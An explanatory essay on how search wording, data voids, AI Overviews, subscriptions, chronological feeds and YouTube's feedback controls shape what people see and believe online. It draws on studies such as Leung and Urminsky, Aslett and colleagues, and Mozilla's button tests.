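The order of search results matters because people rarely look far down the list. Golebiewski and boyd report that fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page. Clicks can also reinforce a lopsided order. In their example, image searches for "CEO" mostly returned white men, partly because photo agencies labelled few pictures of anyone else as CEOs. If people then clicked mainly on the pictures of white men, those clicks would lead the engine to keep showing them.

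### The query shapes the answer

People can also slant their results by how they word a query, even if the ranking adds no slant. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how the wording of a query affects what people believe afterwards.

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and then wrote a query for each. Between 9% and 34% of the queries leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does. The lean tended to match what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In another study, people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was higher, at 0.34. Only 8% said they had worded the query to confirm what they thought, and leaving them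 out made little difference.

The researchers then assigned queries at random, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs. After some people searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad", their beliefs differed by 1.39 standard deviations. This was the largest gap among the six topics, and the smallest was 0.29. To check whether the wording itself had influenced people, the researchers showed 251 others the same page of caffeine results but varied which query they said had produced it. Beliefs didn't differ between these groups.

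Searching for only one side of a topic can change what people do. In a laboratory study, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

Queries that people write themselves have a smaller effect, since most of them don't lean either way. When Leung and Urminsky let people look up caffeine in their own words, earlier beliefs predicted later ones with a coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.55 when everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". People mostly kept their views in both cases, but the broader query slightly weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs.

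In a small study of 130 people, searching a second time didn't help, probably because they looked for more of the same. Asking people beforehand how the opposite query might have changed their minds roughly halved the gap between the groups. Broader results worked better, and people found them as useful and relevant as results for their own queries. A gardener can get some of this benefit by searching for "prune apple trees winter or summer" instead of "why you should prune apple trees in summer".

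This matters little when a question has one plain answer. Leung and Urminsky give the example of the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, for which a broader search would only add clutter. They also expect a smaller effect when people hold strong views they don't want to change.

### Searching to check a doubtful story

Guides to spotting misinformation often tell people to search for a suspicious story before believing it. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues found that following this advice made people more likely to believe false stories in all five experiments they ran in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021 (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023).

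The researchers picked popular new articles every day from mainstream and low-quality news sites, and six professional fact-checkers judged whether each was true. In the first experiment, participants rated articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers told a random half of them to search online first. Searching raised the chance that someone rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%.

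The second experiment asked the same people to rate an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had called it true changed their answer to false. Belief in false articles rose by about as much when other participants searched for the same articles months later, by which time fact-checks could have appeared, and when the articles were about COVID-19.

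In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their queries and the first ten Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The increase appeared among people who got at least 10% of their links from unreliable news sites, which could mean one link in the first ten. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. This comparison is correlational, because people who got unreliable results had typed different queries and may have differed in other ways.

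The results depended on what they typed. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those brought up at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The false article itself accounts for part of that gap, but without it the figures are still 57% and 18%. For one false article, which warned of an "engineered famine", queries with "famine" alone never returned an unreliable site, while 63% of those with "engineered famine" did. Reliable news organisations don't use that phrase, so searching for it mostly finds sites that do.

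Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, so the advice to search can still help, depending on how many of the articles someone checks are true. In the first experiment, searching produced 7.2 more correct ratings per 100 true articles and 5.7 more mistakes per 100 false ones, so it would help on balance if more than 44% of the articles were true. In the second, the gain on true articles was only 2.1 per 100, an uncertain estimate, and the loss on false ones was 7.1, so searching would help only if more than 77% were true. For people who search only when something looks suspicious, the share of true articles is probably lower than that.

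*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a contrary finding. After 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched the internet, their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The findings may differ because these people found the videos fairly unconvincing to begin with, whereas many of the people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments were judging articles that looked like ordinary news. Search results about the pandemic may also have been better.

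A new false story is hard to check by searching, because sites like the one that published it have copied it and better sources haven't covered it yet. A search for how to prune an apple tree doesn't have these problems.

### Subjects with few good results

Michael Golebiewski of Bing coined the term "data void" for a query that has few or no good results. A search engine can't rank a reliable page first if nobody has written one. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), danah boyd recalls that search engines were built to return something and never indicated when there was too little information.

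Many data voids are harmless. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. The first page of results for its name was mostly automatically generated pages about weather and property. But anyone who wanted to reach people searching for that name could easily have got a page onto the first screen.

When news breaks, people search for terms that have few existing results, and others compete to supply them. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman's name to Antifa, a left-wing movement that had nothing to do with the attack. They got the claim onto the first page of search results and into the suggested queries. Journalists then wrote about the rumour, and because search engines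 give news sites extra weight, even articles debunking it made the association more visible.

According to a project by the Assembly Fellowship (2020), voids of this kind soon fill with proper reporting, while those around obscure terms can last for years and slowly collect bad material. Some people exploit voids around obscure terms by inventing a phrase, publishing pages that use it, and encouraging others to search for it. People who search for the phrase feel like independent researchers. By the definition above they are, since nobody chose their goal for them, but whoever invented the phrase chose their search terms and therefore their results.

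A later edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* notes that voids also occur within social media services, because search there usually covers only what the service hosts. A university may have an excellent web page about a rare apple disease, but if it hasn't made a video about it, a gardener searching YouTube may find only a video from someone selling a spray.

*Data Voids* relies on examples and doesn't estimate how common the problem is. The best figures come from Aslett and colleagues' fifth experiment, where 38% of people searching about false articles saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those searching about true ones. Even for popular false stories, most people's first ten results included no site the researchers classed as unreliable.

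### When Google writes the answer

Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, at the top of many results pages. They reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Most research on search and belief, including Aslett and colleagues' experiments, predates them.

On subjects other than health, overviews rely more on user-generated content, such as anonymous social media posts, than ordinary search results do, according to research cited in *Does the Citation Matter?*.

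Bonk reports another study in which Overviews regularly gave incorrect information and made claims that the cited sources didn't support. Readers can't confirm unsupported claims from the links provided, even when the claims are true.

Readers could catch such claims by opening the sources, but they almost never do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the browsing of a panel of users, who clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview. They also clicked on fewer results of any kind and were more likely to stop browsing than on pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the person and the type of query. People may stop because the summary answered their question, so the clicks alone don't show that they were misled.

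Quality varies by subject. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. A featured snippet is a passage Google copies from a single website. When a results page showed both a snippet and an AI Overview, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

Overviews also change what users see in a data void. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* that Google often shows an Overview when it can't match a query to any web page. Sometimes the Overview only says that the query looks like a typing error, which is less misleading than a page of poor results. The danger is a fluent answer based on little evidence. In *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) give the example of someone who looks up "15-minute cities", an urban planning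 idea that conspiracy theorists describe as a plot to restrict movement. Their research found that the summaries supported some conspiracy theories.

Slanted queries are also a problem when people ask an AI system directly. Leung and Urminsky showed people answers from an early version of ChatGPT to slanted questions about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The answers shifted beliefs by about half a standard deviation, even though they mentioned the opposing view. They also found that Bing's AI search sometimes changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching, a simple remedy that any service could apply.

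Nearly all of this evidence is about Google's web search. A gardener who searches on YouTube and picks a video still chooses whom to listen to.

### What search is good for

In 2021, Lukoff and colleagues also held design sessions with 13 YouTube users in Seattle, who sketched changes to the app and compared mock-ups. The users wanted a search bar and no recommendations when they had something specific in mind, such as solving a Rubik's Cube, but preferred to let YouTube choose videos when they wanted to relax. One said that having to search without a goal just meant spending more time.

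Search works best when users know what they want, many competent people have made videos about it, and nobody gains much by deceiving them. A gardener with a diseased apple tree, for example, can compare three or four videos and see next summer whether the advice worked. Search is also easier for people who know a subject's vocabulary. Searching for "apple scab" leads to growers and plant scientists, while "brown spots on apples" could bring up a wide range of results. It often makes sense to search for the right term first, then search again using that term.

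Search works worst in the first hours after a shocking event, for phrases that only one side uses, and for questions that already contain their answer. It helps to describe the claim in neutral words instead of pasting the headline, to look for coverage by organisations that would lose something by being wrong, or to wait a day. People who avoid the feed because they distrust sensational content may be especially likely to run into these problems, since they would want to look up an alarming story.

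Users also can't search for a subject they haven't thought of. Many SwitchTube participants worked around this by searching first and turning on recommendations once a video was playing, so that the suggestions followed from something they had chosen. One participant who mostly used the search-first mode occasionally switched to the recommendations to see what was popular, and discovered that the singer The Weeknd had released a new song.

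## Relying on subscriptions and trusted sources

A subscription can bring up subjects the gardener would never have thought to search for. But she also agrees in advance to receive whatever the source publishes until she cancels. If an orchard's channel stops explaining pruning and starts selling a spray, the sales videos will appear where the pruning videos did. Even so, nobody who mentioned subscriptions in Lukoff and colleagues' survey said that subscriptions reduced their control.

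### What subscribing does on YouTube

Subscribing to a channel is easy to confuse with three other things that often follow from it.

| Step | What the gardener gets | What decides which videos she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribing | A channel on her list | Nothing yet |
| Reading the Subscriptions page | New videos from all the channels on her list | What the channels upload |
| Getting notifications | Alerts on her phone or computer | Her settings and, by default, YouTube's choice of highlights |
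| Seeing the channel on the homepage | Some of its videos, among many others | YouTube's ranking |

By default, YouTube notifies subscribers of only some uploads. It chooses them based on the subscriber's watch history, how often she watches the channel, how often she opens notifications, and how popular some videos are. Someone who subscribes to get away from popularity rankings but relies on these notifications therefore still gets a selection based partly on popularity. She can switch to "All notifications", which covers every long video and live stream but only some Shorts.

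YouTube's homepage doesn't have room for every new video from a user's subscriptions. If the gardener subscribes to 60 channels that each upload three videos a week, 180 new videos have to share a few dozen places with everything else YouTube might recommend.

On the Subscriptions page, all 180 videos would appear, traditionally with the newest first. Birchtree's *How I use YouTube (without the stress it apparently causes other folks)* describes using a bookmark to go straight to this page and skip the homepage. But few people can watch 26 videos a day, so they have to choose by title and thumbnail, and clickbait can still influence their choice.

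YouTube controls the layout of the subscriptions page. In 2024, it tested a "Most relevant" filter there, which was off by default. PiunikaWeb later reported that users complained about a "Most relevant" section at the top of the page, which pushed the latest uploads further down. They said they didn't want a second homepage.

RSS and newsletters depend less on any one service. RSS is a format for listing a website's newest items, and a program called a reader collects these lists from the sites a person has chosen. The Birchtree blogger follows about 100 websites this way, some of which post 20 times a day and others once a year. A newsletter comes by email, so changes to a social media service's ranking don't stop it from reaching subscribers, although a spam filter may.

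### What the trust rests on

A subscriber can't check a source's future videos, so she needs evidence that they will be good. The most direct evidence is the source's track record. Suppose good gardening channels give sound advice 95% of the time and poor ones 70%, and a new channel is equally likely to be either. If a subscriber tries five of its tips and they all work, the chance that it is a good channel rises to 82%, because a good channel is 4.6 times as likely to get all five right (0.95⁵/0.7⁵). If a sixth tip fails, the chance drops to 43%, because a poor channel is six times as likely to give a bad tip.

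Users can judge a source by trying its advice only if they see a clear result, which often doesn't happen. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Body Management Information Practices on a Female-dominant Platform*, interviewed 18 Chinese women who looked for advice on diet, exercise and weight on RedNote, a Chinese social media and shopping service. Many had seen no change from the methods they tried, often because they had tried them only once or twice, so they had to judge the people giving the advice in other ways.

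Some users trusted popular accounts. One said a blogger with many followers was relatively trustworthy, and another thought certified bloggers with a large fan base wouldn't risk their reputation. Others preferred smaller accounts. One woman avoided very big bloggers because their posts seemed mass-produced, while smaller bloggers felt like real people.

Advertising was part of the reason. Brands seek out accounts with many followers, and agencies arrange the deals for a share of the income. One interviewee suspected that fashion bloggers with hundreds of thousands of followers were promoting a company's products, so she checked whether everything they recommended came from the same company. This is a better test than follower numbers, because small accounts can take money too. The objection to advertising also differs from the objection to popularity in the view-count theory, because it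 concerns who pays the source and would apply even if no feed ranked anything.

Some of the women trusted accounts more if the owner had credentials. RedNote labels accounts whose owners have proved that they hold a professional qualification, and one interviewee followed certified fitness coaches although she wasn't sure what the certificates were worth. A certificate shows that someone has had training, which makes them more likely to be right about that subject but not about others, so a qualified fitness coach may still know little about nutrition.

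Several women also trusted people who seemed ordinary and sincere. They liked quick snapshots of a meal or a weighing scale, and distrusted heavily edited selfies. But someone may sincerely report losing weight on a diet that would harm other people, and those for whom it failed are less likely to post about it. Familiar posts can also affect people who don't trust them. One woman thought the fasting posts on RedNote were unhealthy, yet she ended up eating less after seeing them.

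The women volunteered in response to the researchers' RedNote posts, so the interviews show some reasons people trust a source, but not how common each reason is.

### Subscribing to extreme channels

According to step 4 of the view-count theory, search and subscriptions avoid the selection that favours sensational content. A newest-first page avoids the ranking, but it still shows sensational content to anyone who subscribes to a sensational source. Research on political extremism shows how this can happen, although an extreme channel isn't necessarily a sensational one.

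*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, is based on the browsing of 1,181 Americans, recorded between July and December 2020. The researchers recruited them from a survey of 4,000 people, which included extra groups of heavy YouTube users and people who had expressed strong resentment towards women or racial minorities. They weighted the results to resemble the US adult population. Their browser extension saved both the videos people watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them.

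Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* describes a study that used lists of channels that academics and journalists had classified. The "alternative" channels included those of men's rights activists and opponents of social justice campaigns, and the "extremist" channels included white supremacist ones.

About 15% of participants saw at least one video from an alternative channel and 6% saw one from an extremist channel, compared with 44% for mainstream media channels. Only 1.7% of participants (about 20 people) accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% (about seven people) accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones.

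Subscribers to the channel that posted the video accounted for 61% of views of alternative videos and 55% of views of extremist ones. Including subscribers to any channel of the same kind raises these figures to 93% and 85%. Among people who had watched at least one alternative video, those who subscribed to an alternative channel averaged 62 minutes a week, while those who didn't averaged 0.2 minutes.

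The heaviest viewers of alternative channels tended to hold hostile views already. Chen and colleagues had 851 participants' answers to a 2018 survey that measured hostile sexism on a scale from 1 to 5. Their model predicted that someone with the lowest score would watch these channels for 0.4 minutes a week and someone with the highest for 383 minutes, although the second figure is very uncertain (95% interval 76 to 1,933). Racial resentment was also associated with more viewing, but not after the researchers accounted for hostile sexism.

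The researchers tested whether recommendations led people to more extreme channels by counting how often a visit to a video met four conditions, added one at a time.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme kind than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
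| The person didn't subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 3% of participants were therefore drawn towards a more extreme kind of channel that they hadn't already chosen, at least during these months. People who subscribed to no alternative channel received 47% of YouTube's recommendations for alternative videos, but they far outnumbered the subscribers, so each of them saw few.

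This is evidence that avoiding recommendations isn't enough to avoid extreme content. But it doesn't show how people came to subscribe. As *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out, recommendations may have introduced viewers to these channels in the first place. That could have happened before YouTube changed its system in 2019. The extension also missed everything people watched on their phones.

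Subscribing also affected recommendations, because YouTube uses subscriptions to choose what to suggest. Nyhan told Dartmouth that YouTube was "funneling" such content to subscribers "in ways that are of great concern". Someone who subscribes to a sensational channel but still uses the homepage can expect to see similar videos there.

### Moving people to a following feed

Experiments that randomly assign people a newest-first feed can show how it affects those who wouldn't have chosen it. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, ran such an experiment on Facebook and Instagram with researchers at Meta. For three months around the 2020 US election, some consenting users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking.

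People spent less time on newest-first feeds than on ranked ones. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that people with Facebook's ranked feed spent 73% more time there each day than the average active American user, while those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more. The newest-first group therefore spent about a fifth less time there than the ranked group (1.37/1.73 = 0.79). Some of that time went to other services with ranked feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports increases of 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the whole study.

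The newest-first feeds also contained a different mix of posts. Each change below is relative to that service's share in the first column.

| Content | Facebook, average share | Facebook, change | Instagram, average share | Instagram, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

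On Facebook, switching to a newest-first feed cut uncivil posts from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%, but raised posts from untrustworthy sources from about 2.6% to 4.4%. The drop in incivility fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's newest-first feed contained less anger than its ranked one. A newest-first feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often, so a page that posts 20 times a day gets 140 times as much space as one that posts once a week, however little people want to read it. The switch also removes any demotion of bad sources by the ranking.

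In late 2020, that demotion was unusually strong. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, many of them to limit false claims of election fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would normally have had about 3.4% untrustworthy content (2.6/0.76). The newest-first feed's 4.4% would then be 28% higher than the ranked feed's share, instead of 69% higher.

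This correction is rough because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. It suggests that Facebook's usual ranking does less to keep out untrustworthy sources than the experiment implied.

Many people's exposure also differs widely from the average. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) used data on all active American adults and found that most exposure to untrustworthy sources was concentrated among relatively few users. Someone who follows only careful sources would probably see little untrustworthy content in a newest-first feed.

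Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, polarisation or other main attitudes. A later experiment on X, in which people moved in both directions, offers one possible reason.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American X users to either the ranked For You feed or the newest-first Following feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Before the experiment, 76% had been using For You, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on for some people and off for others.

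A browser extension collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in Following were much less popular, with a median of 40 likes compared with 933 in For You. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in Following and 11% in For You, which had more posts from entertainment accounts and political activists.

Turning the ranking on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index, but turning it off had no significant effect on them. Neither change affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

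Gauthier and colleagues think the ranking had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. Among people who started on the Following feed, 11.7% of those moved to For You followed at least one conservative account after the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 members of this group, so the gap is about ten people. Posts from the newly followed accounts then appeared in the Following feed too, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people moved to For You than for those who had stayed. People who had used For You from the start and then left it kept following the accounts they had found there.

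People who chose the Following feed before the experiment may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control, so they may respond differently to the same posts. But if the explanation is right, a following feed still shows posts from some accounts that the user followed because of the ranking. A user who wants to avoid the ranking's influence would also need to review the accounts they follow.

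### Finding sources worth following

Most people build their list of sources while using ranked feeds, so someone who avoids feeds needs another way to find new sources. Research on following feeds can easily miss this problem. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated switching Italian Twitter to a newest-first feed. In the simulation, people's attention spread more evenly over politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different groups overlapped more. But users could only retweet accounts they had retweeted the month before, so they never discovered new ones.

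A subscription list also shrinks unless the user adds to it. If one in ten of the remaining channels stops publishing each year, fewer than half will still be publishing after seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

YouTube's advice on finding channels relies mostly on recommendations. It suggests browsing popular channels by category or looking at the homepage, where the selection depends on what the viewer has watched and what is trending. YouTube also lists related channels after someone subscribes to one. For a person who distrusts popularity, the most useful suggestion is to search for a subject and filter the results to show channels.

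A good way to start is to search for an answer that can be checked. If the gardener looks up how to treat apple scab and one grower's advice works, she can try a few more of that grower's videos before subscribing.

A source she already trusts can lead her to others. Suppose one in five gardening channels suits her, but three in five of those the grower recommends do. To find five good ones, she would have to try 25 channels on average if she chose at random, but about eight if she followed the grower's recommendations. But people tend to recommend others who think like them, so if the grower is wrong about when to prune, the recommended channels may be wrong too.

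Links from friends, clubs and other websites bring in sources from outside that circle, and they are a common way to reach videos. In Chen and colleagues' data, about 41% of visits to ordinary YouTube channels came from other sites. For extremist channels the share was 47%, including 9% from loosely moderated social media sites such as Gab and 4chan. A link from a horticultural college is therefore a better reason to try a channel than a link from a site the gardener knows nothing about.

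She could also use the recommendation feed occasionally to find channels that nobody she knows has heard of, then watch them through the Subscriptions page. But the X experiment suggests that even a few weeks of browsing can affect a list of sources long afterwards, so it would be wise to test each new channel's advice and unsubscribe if it proves unreliable.

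## Changing the feed instead of leaving it

People who dislike what a feed shows them can steer it, by acting to change what it shows, or bypass it, by getting content another way, such as searching or reading a subscriptions page. If a gardener who is tired of videos of tree-felling accidents bypasses the feed, how the service ranks its recommendations no longer matters to her. Steering works only if the service records what she does and responds as she expects, so it depends more on whether her theory of how the feed works is right.

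### Which acts count as steering

A simple test is to ask whether the act would still have a point if she never opened the feed again.

| Act | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing "Not interested" | Steering | She wants fewer videos like this one |
| Withholding a like from a video she enjoyed | Steering | She keeps a sign of interest out of her record |
| Deleting videos from her watch history | Steering | She removes signs of interest already there |
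| Turning watch history off | Either | It depends on what the service shows her afterwards |
| Installing an extension that hides the feed | Bypassing | The recommendations still exist, but she doesn't see them |

Her purpose matters too. Someone who deletes her history only for privacy isn't steering, even if her recommendations change as a result.

Turning history off is the hardest case to classify, because its effect depends on the service. In 2023, YouTube stopped showing homepage recommendations to people who have watch history off and little earlier viewing on record, so for them the setting removes the feed, much as a hiding extension does. On a service that shows popular items instead, the same setting would only change the feed's contents.

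Searching gets the gardener her video without the feed and may also change what the feed offers later.

### Two tests of YouTube's buttons

The largest test of YouTube's controls came from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in 2022. It had 22,722 participants and covered almost 568 million videos, according to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*. Participants installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups that determined what the button sent to YouTube: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", "Remove from watch history" or, for a control group, nothing.

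The researchers then compared each rejected video with those YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the rest. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate of bad recommendations in the control group at about 2.3%. Engadget reported that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations and "Not interested" only about 11%.

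If those percentages applied to the 2.3% rate, 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations would resemble a given rejected video when YouTube received no feedback. The number would fall to 13 with the best control and 20 with the worst. These figures are rough because the assistants judged pairs that an early version of the model had selected, not a random sample.

The participants were volunteers who had installed a tool called RegretsReporter, so they probably had more complaints about YouTube than most viewers. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but the buttons might work differently for people with other viewing habits.

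In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) used automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the American political left or the political right. It then repeated a single action up to 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten homepage recommendations before and after.

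Watching videos on a topic raised its share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Pressing "Not interested" then removed 88% of the topic's recommendations on average. For opposition to religion, the share fell from 42% to 2%, or from 21 videos to one. Each share is based on only five accounts with ten recommendations each, but the drop after pressing "Not interested" was statistically significant for all four topics.

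| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Removing videos from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% on videos already watched, 30% on recommended ones |

The two studies' results are similar for "Don't recommend channel" but differ by a factor of eight for "Not interested". A change at YouTube probably doesn't explain the difference, since both studies date from about the same time.

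Part of the gap comes from what else the users did. Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video about the war in Ukraine and then watch three more, which would have signaled interest in the topic. Volunteers in the control group could also still use YouTube's own buttons, which would make the other groups' results look weaker. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems because their accounts only carried out the assigned action, but their result is therefore closer to the best a determined user could achieve than to what most people would get.

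Neither problem explains why "Not interested" gained so much more than the channel button, but repetition might. Each press of "Don't recommend channel" applies to only one channel, however many the user rejects. "Not interested" is vaguer, so YouTube may give little weight to one press and much more to 20 presses about the same subject. The accounts' results fit this explanation. After they used the channel button, almost none of the remaining videos on the topic came from channels they had rejected, but videos on the topic from other channels still made up 16% to 24% of the homepage.

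A YouTube spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. Mozilla therefore partly measured YouTube against a goal that YouTube says it doesn't have. But Mozilla also found that the button for blocking a channel didn't always work. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% in the group whose button was meant to block channels. Some people in that group may have found the channel through search and watched it again, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

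Both studies found that the controls work better on the homepage than beside a playing video. In Liu and colleagues' test, no action significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside a video. This is probably because the current video is strong evidence of what the viewer wants at that moment. If the gardener opens a video of a tree-felling accident, she can expect to see more of them beside it, whichever controls she has used before.

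### Buttons that people don't find or don't trust

Even a control that works well can help few people if many don't know it exists. Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who used YouTube, and weighted 274 usable responses to match YouTube's adult users in age and gender. Only 56% knew about "Not interested", and 35% about "Don't recommend channel". Among those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it in response. If people who get unwanted recommendations are as likely as users overall to know about the button, about 46% of them have used it (0.56 × 0.83). The same estimate for "Don't recommend channel" is about 28%.

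People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" the most effective, at 4.1 out of 5, ahead of "Not interested" at 3.4. This order matches Mozilla's but reverses the one from the tests with automated accounts. It is easier for viewers to notice that a blocked channel has gone than that a subject is gradually appearing less, and someone who stops after two or three presses may never see the gradual change.

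Making the controls easier to reach might increase their use. YouTube's own buttons take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's took one. People who saw Mozilla's button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who didn't, but individuals varied so much that this difference could have been chance. When Mozilla left out anyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, a statistically significant difference. Leaving those people out weakens the evidence, because the button itself could affect who passed that limit.

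Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports what 2,757 of the volunteers said about their attempts to control YouTube. Of those who had used its controls, 39.3% felt their recommendations hadn't changed, 27.6% felt they had, and 23.0% described mixed results. Nearly a quarter of the people with mixed results said that unwanted videos went away but gradually came back. Some blamed themselves for having clicked on clickbait in the meantime.

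These impressions can't show whether the buttons worked, because users never see the feed they would have had without pressing them. Someone whose unwanted recommendations fell from ten a day to six might reasonably say that nothing had changed, because they would still see six a day.

### What watching, liking and searching do

Users mostly steer their feeds without a button for rejecting things. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, 19 of 34 interviewees said they searched for something new to change their recommendations. In *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) measured how well such positive signals work on YouTube, X and Reddit.

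They created 80 automated accounts on each service and gave them all the same starting interest by liking recipe posts. In late May and early June 2024, most of the accounts then took one kind of action five times for each of three subjects: the Kansas City Chiefs (an American football team), elections and fitness. The control accounts took no action on these subjects. The table shows how many percentage points each action added to the subject's share of the homepage, compared with the control accounts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

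| Action | YouTube | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching only | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Searching and opening a result | 17.5* | 0.6 | 4.2* |
| Searching, opening and liking | 21.3* | 2.7 | 3.3* |
| Following or subscribing to an account | 4.3* | 2.6* | Not tested |
| Joining a community | Not tested | 0.4 | 21.7* |

In Habib and colleagues' YouTube results, liking a video added only about four points on average to the effect of searching for it and opening it, though they emphasise how sensitive YouTube is to likes. Nearly all of that came from election videos, where liking raised the increase from 21 points to 34. For fitness videos, the accounts that liked them got a slightly smaller increase than those that only watched. Withholding a like on YouTube therefore probably does little if the gardener watches the video anyway.

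Searching alone barely changed the feed on any of the three services. In the guitar example from Alvarado and colleagues' interviews, a search for tuning advice led to guitar recommendations, but people who search usually watch something they find, and watching it may be what changes the feed. Five searches on a new account also can't show how years of search history affect recommendations.

On X, every action had a weak effect, and only following accounts significantly changed a subject's average share of the feed. The researchers also found signs that X was holding back political posts. X has since rebuilt its system, so these results may no longer apply.

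The best way to steer a feed also depends on the service. Joining a community changed Reddit's homepage about five times as much as opening posts did, while subscribing to a YouTube channel had a quarter of the effect of watching videos. Users who assume that the same action works best on every service may therefore choose the wrong one.

### Unwanted videos that keep returning

TikTok users describe feeds that are hard to change. Vera and Ghosh interviewed 14 current and former users between December 2022 and February 2023 about videos they had tried to get rid of (*They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, 2025). One had let a friend use his phone to look up a health problem, and videos about antibiotics had stayed in his feed ever since. Another said that a single search could affect recommendations for the next five weeks.

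Their attempts to remove such videos mostly failed. One woman filtered out "marriage", "engaged", "bride" and several similar words. TikTok stopped showing her videos with those words but kept showing wedding videos labelled in other ways. Blocking accounts didn't help much either, because the next unwanted video came from someone else. One participant deleted her account because she couldn't get rid of videos about perfectly organised lives, with green juice and exercise at dawn.

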